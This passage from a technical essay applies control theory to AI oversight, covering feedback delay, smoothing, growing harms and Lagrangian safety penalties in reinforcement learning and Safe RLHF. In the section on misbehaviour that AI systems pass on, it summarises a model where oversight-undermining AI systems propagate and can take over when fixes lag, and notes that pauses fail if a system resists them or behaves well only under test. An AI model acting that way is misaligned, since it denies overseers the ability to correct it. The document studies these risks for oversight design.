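When both are four weeks, the highest stable gain is 0.5. Van Beers and colleagues give a similar numerical example for a machine. Their controller tracked its target almost perfectly until they added a gradual lag in the actuator, which made the loop unstable. The lag had the same mathematical form as exponential smoothing. Their drones need filters to keep propeller vibration out of the control signal, and these filters use up some of the delay the drones can tolerate.

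Industrial engineers usually lower the gain as they smooth more. In *Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*, Segovia, Hägglund and Åström treat the filter as part of the process being controlled, since it adds to the apparent delay, and retune the controller to match. In an extended abstract with the same title, Segovia and colleagues give figures for one simulated process. The controller combined integral control with a response to the current error, and they retuned it for each filter to keep roughly the same protection against instability. The total error after a standard disturbance rose from 0.13 without a filter to only 0.18 with the strength they suggest as a default, but to 1.53 with the heaviest filter. With that filter, they had to cut one of the controller's two gains from 4.13 to 0.60 and the other even further, so the disturbance lasted much longer.

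### Noise that smoothing doesn't remove

Inside an integral loop, averaging does less against noise than its formulas suggest. For the loop without pure delay, and with independent errors, the variance that noise causes in the true harm rate is

k N / 2

where N is the variance of a weekly reading multiplied by one week. The time constant T doesn't appear. With k = 0.3 and the chatbot's typical reading error of about 6, noise moves the true harm rate by about 2.4 per 100,000 whether the staff smooth or not.

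Smoothing spreads a chance error over time. The error makes a smaller bump in the smoothed signal, but the bump lasts longer, and the corrections it causes add up to the same total. Integral control is already a form of averaging, because the filter setting reflects every past reading. Lowering k, unlike smoothing, reduces the total correction each reading causes.

When measurements are delayed, smoothing them can make the true harm rate less steady. At k = 0.3 and τ = 2 weeks, noise moves the rate by about 3.4 per 100,000 without smoothing and about 3.8 with T = 4, because the smoothed loop is closer to oscillating and so amplifies slow errors. There are still decent reasons to smooth. The staff's weekly filter changes are smaller and less erratic, which customers may well appreciate, and a manager can read the chart without reacting to every blip.

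### A test on advertising budgets

Engineers at Snap have tried this on a live system. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes a controller that spreads an advertiser's budget over the day. In each control cycle, it compares actual spending with the plan and adjusts a multiplier on the advertiser's bids. The engineers concentrated on small budgets, for which the gain was high, meaning that a small change in the multiplier can cause a large change in spending.

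Their new controller took larger steps when the error was larger. In its standard form it overreacted, and spending repeatedly surged above the plan and then collapsed, a pattern called a limit cycle. They then tried three remedies. The table gives the results as changes from the controller Snap already had in production. Pacing error is the average gap between actual and planned spending, relative to the plan, and volatility is how much the multiplier varied relative to its mean.

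| Version of the new controller | Pacing error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +88% | +133% |
| Observed spending averaged over 20 cycles | +173% | +210% |
| Multiplier averaged over 10 cycles | +70% | −3% |
| Smaller steps, once spending had settled | −13% | −54% |

Averaging the observed spending reduced the noise in the signal but introduced what Apparaju and colleagues call "excessive lag". Spending rose in a staircase pattern as corrections came late, and this version had the worst pacing error and volatility. If the production controller performed the same in each test, averaging raised the pacing error by about 45 percent and the volatility by about a third compared with no averaging. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since a loop that is already swinging because its gain is too high can't tolerate more lag.

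Averaging the multiplier seems to have worked much better, but the comparison is confounded by window length. The multiplier's window was half as long, with a mean lag of 4.5 cycles instead of 9.5, and in a linear loop, averaging before or after the correction has the same effect on stability. The volatility figure also overstates the improvement, because it measures the quantity that the engineers averaged. This version's pacing error was still far above the production controller's.

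Only the version with smaller steps, which amount to a lower gain, beat the production controller on both measures. But while spending was still ramping up, it fell well short of the plan and took nearly half a day to settle.

These experiments concern spending, not harm, and Apparaju and colleagues give no error margins for their figures. An advertising system measures its spending in near real time and can correct it many times a day. A company that grades chatbot answers by hand has fewer, noisier readings and waits longer for them. It therefore has a stronger reason to average than Snap had, but can tolerate less of the lag that averaging adds.

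## Harm that grows before the first report arrives

In the loops so far, a new trick raised the harm rate once, and the rate then stayed constant until staff corrected it. Other harms spread, as when users who learn how to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot tell other users, and the harm rate climbs while staff wait for their data. If it climbs fast enough relative to the delay, no gain will bring it back to the limit.

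### The longest delay a loop can survive

Let p be the rate at which the harm excess grows when nobody corrects it, so that it doubles every 0.69/p weeks. Staff remove harm in proportion to the excess they last measured:

h′(t) = p h(t) − k h(t − τ)

Here h is the departure from a balance in which routine filtering already offsets the spread. When p = 0, this is the earlier loop, which is stable as long as kτ is below π/2.

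Trying solutions of the form e^(st) gives s = p − k e^(−sτ). The gain k must be larger than p, or the harm grows faster than staff remove it. There is also an upper limit, where the loop swings steadily. Setting s = iω there gives

p = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ωτ/(pτ). The tangent of an angle between 0 and π/2 is larger than the angle itself, so a solution exists only if pτ is below 1. As pτ approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls to the lower one, leaving no stable gain. The delay must therefore be shorter than 1/p, or about 1.44 doubling times.

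The table shows the stable gains for a three-week delay.

| Doubling time | Lowest stable gain (per week) | Highest stable gain (per week) |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 0.52 |
| 8 weeks | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 4 weeks | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 3 weeks | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 weeks | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 weeks | none | none |

To see why the bound is at pτ = 1, suppose the gain is exactly p and the harm rate is climbing by 1 a week. A correction based on today's harm rate would cancel the growth, but the actual correction is based on a rate that is τ lower. The uncorrected τ units produce pτ of new growth each week, so if pτ is 1 or more, the harm rate keeps climbing. A much larger gain doesn't help, because it makes the harm rate swing up and down by growing amounts instead.

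A loop near the bound is also fragile. With a four-week doubling time, the largest phase margin any gain can give is about 15°, at k = 0.24, which is half the recommended minimum of 30°. Reaching 30° requires pτ below about 0.31, so with a three-week delay the harm must take nearly seven weeks or longer to double. For the loop to settle well, the delay must therefore be less than half the doubling time.

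### Harm during the wait

Even a stable loop does nothing about the harm that occurs before the first correction. If the excess starts at h₀, it grows to h₀e^(pτ) by the time a correction arrives, and the total over the wait is

h₀(e^(pτ) − 1)/p

Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a week and the excess starts at 10 harmful answers a week. Over three weeks, that adds up to 30 extra harmful answers if the harm doesn't spread, 39 if it doubles every four weeks, 53 if it doubles every two weeks and 101 if it doubles every week. The gain doesn't appear in the formula, so staff cannot reduce these totals by correcting harder afterwards. When harm is growing, shortening the delay reduces the total more than proportionally. With a two-week doubling time, halving the wait from six weeks to three cuts the total from about 200 to 53.

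The wait matters even more if staff can correct only so much at a time. In the earlier example without growth, a cap of 6 per 100,000 on each weekly change kept the swings from growing forever. But when harm spreads, it can grow faster than the same cap allows staff to reduce it. With a four-week doubling time, an excess above about 35 grows by more than 6 a week. An outbreak that starts at 21 passes that level before the first correction arrives, while staff could just barely have contained one that started at 20.

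The exponential formula eventually stops applying because only a limited number of people want to use a given trick. This limits how much harm the trick can do, and in an unstable loop, harm ends up at that limit.

### Acting on the trend

Staff could respond to how fast harm is rising as well as to its level. Engineers call this derivative control. The loop becomes

h′(t) = p h(t) − k h(t − τ) − g h′(t − τ)

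where g is the strength of the response to the trend. For a steady climb, this response removes a fraction g of the weekly rise, so the climb dies out if pτ is below 1 + g. But g has to stay below 1. Any sudden change in the trend comes back after a time τ with its direction reversed and its size multiplied by g, and with g at 1 or above these echoes never fade. The bound on pτ therefore moves from 1 to just under 2, or about 2.9 doubling times. The two-week doubling time in the table, which had no stable gain, now has a range of them. With g = 0.5, any k between about 0.35 and 0.51 works.

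Trends are noisier than levels. Chance moves the chatbot's weekly reading by about 6 near the limit, so it moves the difference between two readings by about 8.5. An excess of 10 that doubles every two weeks grows by only about 4 in its first week. Staff could average the trend over more weeks, but that would add the kind of lag the trend was meant to offset.

### What engineers learned from unstable aircraft

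Control engineers have met this problem in machines that diverge when left alone. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) used the example of balancing a stick on one's hand. A long stick falls slowly and is easy to balance. A shorter stick falls faster, and below about a foot and a half, balancing it becomes much harder because human perception and muscles are too slow.

The general limit depends on how the rate of divergence compares with the *available bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the loop responds as its designers intended. With any controller, feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others, and the total amplification is larger if the system is unstable. As a rule of thumb for aircraft, Stein recommended an available bandwidth at least ten times the rate of divergence.

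The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of this. Without correction, a deviation grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, doubling in a little over a tenth of a second. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, less than seven times that rate. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military stability margins, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein said the limit was discovered late partly because sophisticated design software had hidden it from the engineers.

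Stein also showed that an unstable system with limited correction is stable only for small disturbances. In simulations of the X-29, the aircraft followed small commands, but slightly larger ones drove its control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, likewise warn that noise or disturbances can make stabilisation impossible when they demand more correction than is available. Stabilisation failed for this reason in the outbreak of 21.

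### Misbehaviour that AI systems pass on

Jailbreaks spread through people, but misbehaviour could also spread through AI systems that help build their successors. The research group EleutherAI published a model of this in 2026. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into a cooperative pool, which tends to produce systems that support human oversight, and an uncooperative pool, which tends to produce systems that undermine it. Each pool reproduces itself, and a small part of the cooperative pool's output accidentally "leaks" into the uncooperative one.

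In the central case, developers can observe half of the uncooperative behaviour. They fix known problems with a half-life of about four months, an estimate based on how quickly misbehaviour scores fell across generations of models in five of Anthropic's published model reports. Since AI labour doubles every five months in the model, new problems appear before developers have fixed the old ones. As a result, the fixes cover only about 28 percent of uncooperative behaviour at the start.

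The uncooperative share begins at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. It crosses 10 percent roughly 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain parameters at random, the share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of cases.

Fixing problems faster helps only up to a point. In the central case, developers would have to fix problems about six times as fast to keep the share below 10 percent. Even extremely fast fixing would leave it at about 8 percent, because developers cannot fix problems that nobody has observed. Roughly tripling the monitoring effort would also bring the share below 10 percent. Slow correction and incomplete measurement are separate failures in the model, whereas the chatbot example combines them.

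The harm signal helps predict the outcome, but only weakly. If observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent. But for every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour never differs from the good path's by more than two percentage points.

The 25 percent figure deserves little weight. EleutherAI says the model works best when the cooperative pool is much larger than the uncooperative one, and is less informative when the uncooperative share is above 10 percent, as it is in the central result. Several important parameters rest on weak proxies. The model also treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true now. If only a tenth of it were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent.

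The model has two further gaps for studying delay. First, its policies are fixed, so developers never tighten restrictions when observed misbehaviour rises. The model therefore can't show the overshoot that a responsive overseer might cause, and it never applies fixes to cooperative labour by mistake. Second, problems are fixed at a steady rate instead of after a fixed wait, so some disappear almost at once. As with smoothing, this is gentler than a pure delay with the same average. One suggestion in an appendix is to split the fixing process into stages, which would be closer to how reviews work.

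### When development speeds up but review doesn't

A review time that is short enough today may become too long if AI development speeds up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

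METR measured progress in capabilities, not how fast any harm spreads, so the link to oversight is an inference. Suppose some harm grows in step with AI development, for instance because each new model helps build the next and passes on its faults. If development doubles in speed, the harm's growth rate p doubles too. With a four-week doubling time and a three-week review, pτ is 0.52, and staff can control the harm. At twice the speed, the doubling time is two weeks and pτ is 1.04, just past the bound, even though review takes no longer than before. Staff could still control the harm if development sped up by a factor of 1.4, but not by a factor of 2.9.

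The same inference applies to EleutherAI's model. It measures time by the growth of AI labour, so fixing automatically speeds up when that growth does. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months but fixes kept their four-month half-life, the fix rate per doubling would halve. With half of all misbehaviour still observed, the share covered by fixes would drop from 28 to about 19 percent. EleutherAI finds that in its model, a fix rate below the central value leads to full takeover by the uncooperative pool.

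Some reviews are already slow on this scale. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July 15, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm. But when progress is twice as fast, a 16-week delay spans as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

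Reviewers can use AI too, which would shorten τ. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse a race in which a fixed share of AI labour works on oversight and the rest on capabilities. Whether oversight keeps pace in the long run depends almost entirely on how productive extra labour is in each field and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The size of the share affects the timing but not which field eventually wins, unless the two are exactly balanced. Li and colleagues caution that safety spending is still useful because it can gain time. Nobody has good measurements of how productive extra labour is in oversight research, so it would be rash to assume that faster AI will shorten reviews by as much as it speeds up development.

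### Pausing until the measurements catch up

A developer can stop a training run, test the model for as long as necessary, correct it and continue, which a pilot can't do with an unstable aircraft in mid-air. If the harm stops growing during the test, the time spent testing no longer counts towards the delay.

Suppose an AI process runs for one week at a time, and its excess harm would double in two weeks of running. After each week, the developer pauses the process, measures the excess and removes a fraction K of it before resuming. The excess grows by a factor of 1.41 in each running week, so the loop is stable if K is more than about 29 percent. This threshold is the same whether the test takes three weeks or three months, because the excess doesn't grow during the pause. Without the pause, proportional correction could not control the same harm if the delay were three weeks.

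The option matters most for AI systems that learn continually or help build their successors. If developers had only one chance to set such a system's values, they would have to get them almost exactly right, since small errors could compound over many rounds. If they can check the system after every round, they need only a reasonable start and corrections that reliably push in the right direction, not a complete theory of how the system changes. If each round involves retraining a large model, it may well take weeks or months anyway, which leaves time for people to take part.

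This argument is sound for delay, but it requires tests that detect the problem. A pause gives the tests more time but doesn't help with misbehaviour they can't detect, which is why even very fast fixing left 8 percent in EleutherAI's model. The system also must not resist the pause or behave well only during tests. Finally, the developer has to schedule pauses in advance, because a pause that begins only when the harm signal passes a threshold comes late, after the harm has been growing for a time τ.

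Regular pauses also slow the growth. Li and colleagues model AI research in which each improvement speeds up later research. With no lag and illustrative parameters, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months, a sign that the equations have broken down. If each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can speed up research, capability stays finite at every date, although it still grows faster than exponentially. This result fails if some improvements help researchers immediately.

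All of this works best where one party controls the whole process, as with a training run or a model that runs only on the company's own servers. Even then, a company that takes its chatbot offline stops that chatbot's harmful answers, but users can still share the trick, which may work on other chatbots. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't pause the model because other people can run and modify their own copies. The harm keeps growing while the developer investigates.

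Competing developers are a harder case, because a company that pauses alone slows only its own part of the growth and may fall behind the others. EleutherAI notes that being able to halt AI development completely would require concentrating a huge amount of power in a regulator. It suggests a milder measure, in which developers build new AI with older, better-proven systems instead of the newest ones. This would give measurements time to catch up without stopping work, but a company that did it alone would still progress somewhat more slowly than its rivals.

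## Safety penalties that are updated during training

When developers train a model under a safety limit, the training software runs the oversight loop by itself. It looks for the model with the highest reward whose average cost, or harm score, stays at or below a limit d. Reward measures how well the model does its task. (In the weekly rule, d stood for the age of a measurement. From here on it is the cost limit.) The software combines the two into one score,

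reward − λ × (cost − d)

and updates the model to raise it. If the safety penalty λ is too small, causing harm pays off for the model. If λ is too large, the model gives up reward for more safety than the developers asked for. Since the right value is hard to know in advance, the software adjusts it after each batch of outputs:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(cost − d))

The max keeps the penalty from turning negative, because a negative penalty would reward harm. This is the Lagrangian method, and it is a form of integral control because λ is the gain K times a running total of past harm excesses.

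### Why the penalty overshoots

Because a larger λ changes the model only gradually, this loop has a lag even when the measurements are perfect.

To see the effect, reduce the policy (the model's way of choosing actions or answers) to a single number θ, its distance from the best policy that respects the limit. Measure λ as its distance from the value that would hold the policy there. Near this balance point,

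θ′ = −aθ − cλ

λ′ = αcθ

Here c is how much the cost rises per unit of θ, so cθ is the harm excess. The number a is how strongly training pulls the policy back when the penalty is right, and α is the gain K written as a rate. Differentiating the first line and inserting the second gives

θ″ + aθ′ + αc²θ = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with stiffness αc² and friction a. As long as a is positive, every swing dies out, so the loop is stable. It overshoots if αc² is larger than a²/4.

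The penalty keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. As with the filters, a push with that much lag neither shrinks nor enlarges a swing, so the swing dies out only because of the friction a.

Now let the software average the cost before adding it to the penalty, with time constant T:

T m′ = cθ − m

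λ′ = αm

Trying solutions of the form e^(st) gives

T s³ + (1 + aT)s² + a s + αc² = 0

A cubic with positive coefficients describes a stable loop exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means

αc² < a² + a/T

Averaging delays the penalty by more than a quarter of a cycle, so part of the penalty amplifies the oscillation. The oscillation dies out only if the damping is stronger than this effect. The table shows a hypothetical loop with a = 0.02 per step and αc² = 0.0016.

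| Time constant T (steps) | Length of one swing (steps) | Size of each swing relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162 | 20% |
| 10 | 169 | 64% |
| 16.7 | 181 | 100% |
| 50 | 241 | 213% |

The exponential average from the chatbot example (w = 0.05, mean age 19 steps) would be slightly too long to keep this loop stable. But if αc² is less than a², the loop is stable no matter how long the average is.

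Proofs that the method converges usually assume that the penalty changes more slowly than the policy. In the spring model, a small enough α prevents overshoot. But a slow penalty can leave the policy above its limit for much of the training run.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised that the usual penalty update is integral control. In one of their runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the penalty oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They replaced the update with a PID controller, which keeps the integral term and adds a proportional term that responds to the current error and a derivative term that responds to its trend.

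Their algorithm starts with the running total I and the previous cost both at zero. After each batch, it does the following:

1. Compute the excess, Δ = cost − d.
2. Compute the rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, cost − previous cost).
3. Add the excess to the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set the penalty, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
5. Store the cost as the previous cost for the next round.

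Step 2 counts a fall in cost as zero, so the derivative term raises the penalty when cost rises but does not lower it when cost falls. The floor in step 3 prevents a long safe period from building up a large negative total, which would keep the penalty too low after harm returned. With K_P and K_D at zero, the algorithm reduces to the usual update.

In the spring model, the proportional term adds K_P c² to the friction. For the loop in the table without averaging, K_P c² = 0.06 would be just enough to remove the overshoot.

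Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs cost for touching hazards, which often lie in its way. They ran 104 copies of the simulation at once and, after every 128 time steps, updated the penalty once and the policy several times. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, or about eight of these rounds. When it ends, its total cost partly reflects policies up to eight rounds old, so the loop averages old data even without added smoothing.

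With the usual update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. On one of the harder tasks, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. Stooke and colleagues also varied the integral gain, K_I, over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting, and added up the violations over each run. The proportional term reduced this total in every environment when K_I was below 0.1.

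Raising K_I alone also made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The spring model predicts the smaller swings, because a stiffer spring turns the weight back sooner. But the robots earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes, whereas a controller with a proportional term and K_I = 0.001 kept it fairly steady.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a demonstration on the same hard task. In further runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, and the term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

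The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten had the same effect as dividing all the controller's gains by ten. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient.

### Where smoothing does no harm

Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms of their controller because the cost estimates were noisy. The average for the proportional term also has w = 0.05. For the derivative term, they used w = 0.1, which gives a mean age of nine updates, and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one. They applied no such smoothing to the running total.

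That exception matters. If the software averages only the proportional term, the spring model gives

T s³ + (1 + aT)s² + (a + K_P c² + αc²T)s + αc² = 0

The product of the middle coefficients now exceeds the product of the outer two for every T, so a longer average cannot by itself make the loop unstable, though it does weaken the damping. An overseer with noisy data can therefore smooth the immediate response, as long as the running total uses fresh data.

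Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, studied this arrangement without the derivative term and called it νPI:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)(cost − d)

λ = λ₀ + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (sum of all excesses so far)

As before, λ cannot go below zero. With ν = 0, this is an ordinary PI controller.

Momentum, a standard way to speed up training, does not damp the penalty's swings. It adds part of the previous update to the current one. When applied to λ, it averages the excess before accumulating it, which is the kind of smoothing that destabilises the spring model. Negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous update, can damp the swings.

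Sohrabi and colleagues tested the methods on a small classification problem with known correct penalties, and tuned each method to come as close to these as possible after 5,000 steps. Only νPI converged to them. Every method still classified the training data perfectly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the others had failed to converge. In another test, which limited how many parameters an image-recognition network could use, the plain update overshot and made the network smaller than required, while νPI removed the overshoot.

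They also preferred to update the penalty first and then train the model with the new value. Earlier work had shown that in simple games with no friction, updating both sides from values that are one step old makes the swings grow, while updating them in turn keeps the swings bounded.

Two other remedies change the running total. One resets the penalty to zero as soon as the cost drops below the limit, but Sohrabi and colleagues point out that a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) instead replaces the sum of past excesses with a weighted average, because the sum can grow very fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. But the average falls to zero after the excess does, so if staying at the limit requires a positive penalty, the loop has a lasting error that integral control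 would normally remove.

### Mixed results in later comparisons

Other researchers have had less success with PID penalties. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. In one driving task, PID had a lower average cost than the plain update (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1 percent of episodes had costs above 83, compared with above 64 for the plain update.

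Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carried out 2,480 training runs on eight robot tasks. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10. They then compared the best fixed penalty, the plain update and a PI controller at two cost limits, with ten runs for each combination.

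No method was consistently best. Among methods that met the limit on average, the plain update earned the most reward in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the PI controller in six and the fixed penalty in two. In the remaining combination, every method exceeded the limit. The plain update exceeded the limit in four combinations altogether, and the PI controller in seven.

These results provide little evidence about damping, however, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one PI setting, with both gains at 0.0001. They acknowledge this limitation. When the gains are equal, the proportional term counts the latest excess a second time, so the controller is almost purely integral. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, usually far above their integral gains.

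The PI controller may also have been too slow. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, its average cost was 27 at the end of training. With its gain, an excess of 17 adds only about 3 to the penalty over an entire run. Moreover, the comparison covers only the last 5 percent of training, when many swings may already have died out.

The study is better evidence that one setting won't suit every limit. On some tasks, tightening the limit reduces reward slightly at first and much more as the limit gets stricter. Measured harm also varied widely between runs with identical settings, so a method that met the limit on average could still exceed it in a particular run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

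*Lagrangian Methods*, from OmniSafe, the software library used in this study, describes the tuning problem. If the initial penalty or its learning rate is too large, the policy earns less reward, and if either is too small, the policy may violate its limit.

### Estimating what pushes the cost around

Part of the difficulty is that the policy keeps changing, so the penalty that worked a moment ago may no longer be right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to estimate such changes and cancel them. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control. It treats everything that accelerates or slows the cost, apart from the penalty, as a single disturbance f. A running calculation called an observer compares the cost's actual movement with the movement expected from the penalty, and corrects its estimate f̂ accordingly:

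f̂′ = ω(f − f̂)

The estimate is therefore an exponential average of the disturbance with time constant 1/ω. ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls gradually to d. This avoids a sharp correction early in training, when the policy is usually far from safe.

Substituting the estimate into the penalty formula gives proportional, integral and derivative terms that act on the distance from the moving target, plus an adjustment for the target's acceleration. With a fixed ω, ADRC is therefore a PID controller with linked gains and a moving limit. Its more distinctive parts are the moving limit and the rule for choosing ω from recent cost data.

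The table shows how often the cost exceeded its limit during training, in percent, for four common learning algorithms on two robot tasks.

| Algorithm and task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
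| TD3, CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in all eight rows, but the improvement was negligible in two of them, and results varied a lot between runs. With PPO on RacecarGoal, for example, the standard deviations were around 20 percentage points. Even with ADRC, the cost exceeded its limit for 29 to 71 percent of training, which would be unacceptable if the violations did real damage.

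In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, ADRC had a violation rate of 33 percent, compared with 79 percent for PID. ADRC's rate rose to 65 percent without the moving target and to 54 percent without ω. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tightening the limit gradually, which a developer could try with any penalty update.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, ADRC estimates the disturbance with less error and less lag than integral control. The theorem doesn't compare ADRC with PID. ADRC still needs tuning, since changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent.

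A simpler way to respond immediately is to add a term that grows with the square of the excess. In the spring model, this increases the friction, as a proportional term does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term in a system that sets a separate penalty for each situation the robot may face. A neural network produces these penalties, and an overshoot in one situation can spread to similar ones, which makes the swings worse than with a single penalty.

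### The penalty in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to a language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's preferences and gives each of the language model's answers a single score that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately, and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

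Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Since this is hard to enforce, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. They set the limit at 0 in the first of three training rounds and at −3 in the other two. The penalty update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(cost − d)

The penalty update estimates the cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores, then accumulates that estimate. Smoothing before accumulation can destabilise the loop, and the update has no proportional or derivative term to damp the swings.

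The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the gain depend on λ. For small steps, the update adds about αλ²(cost − d) to the penalty. With α = 0.04, as in the last two rounds, and a steady excess of 1, the penalty takes about 13 updates to rise from 1 to 2, but about 225 to rise from 0.1 to 1. This loop could therefore respond very slowly to new harm after a long safe period.

At high penalties the risk is the opposite, because the gain of the penalty update is 25 times as large at λ = 5 as at λ = 1. Safe RLHF also divides the model's update by 1 + λ, so the model responds about a third as strongly to a change in the penalty at λ = 5 as at λ = 1. Near the balance point, the gain of the whole loop is still about eight times as large.

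Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the penalty update, because between rounds the researchers also collected new data and added prompts that had made the previous model fail. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

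Dai and colleagues write that changes in harm are "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". The speed depends on the length of the moving average. A public run script from PKU-Alignment, the group behind Safe RLHF, averages the cost over 128 episodes, where an episode is one answer to one prompt. Each processor handles 16 answers per batch. If each keeps its own record, the average covers the last eight batches, and its data are 3.5 batches old on average. If eight processors shared one record, the average would cover only the latest batch and add no lag. The script also sets "lambda_update_delay_steps", which apparently controls the wait before the first penalty update, to zero, so it adds no delay.

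A lag of 3.5 batches is probably harmless when the penalty is small. With that lag, swings in the loop from the first table would grow only if the stiffness exceeded about 0.006, nearly four times the actual 0.0016. But if those numbers applied at λ = 1, the stiffness would be about 0.013 at λ = 5, the highest penalty the script allows, and the swings would grow. The values of a and c for a language model are unknown, so this is only a reason to test the loop at high penalties as well as low ones.

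Later work has partly kept this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same logarithmic update and moving average for models that also process images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a method that would guarantee a high probability of meeting it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off when the model generates an answer.

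*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. This keeps the penalty from oscillating, but it also means the penalty won't adjust if the developers choose the wrong value or the model changes during training.

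## Training with cost estimates of different ages

The equations for the safety penalty used one number for the cost, but training software often uses two. The policy learns from a cost critic, a model that predicts how much harm an action will cause. Improving the policy requires an estimate of which changes would lower the cost, and a count of past harm doesn't provide one. The software adjusts the penalty using the measured cost, usually a plain average over recent data, because this adjustment depends only on how far the cost is from the limit.

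The critic trains on past data, so its predictions lag when conditions change, while the measured cost changes at once. Baelde (2026) shows in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* that this mismatch can cause swings in a loop that would otherwise settle. The paper is motivated by online advertising, where the "cost" is spending and the same increase in a bid buys far more at 9 pm than at 3 am. A chatbot that kept learning from its users might face a similar daily cycle if, say, more of its evening users wanted forbidden answers.

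### How a disagreement feeds a swing

The spring model in the previous section hid the policy's step size inside its other constants. Writing it out as η, and giving each update its own figure for how much the cost rises per unit of θ, gives

θ′ = −η(aθ + c_p λ)

λ′ = αc_m θ

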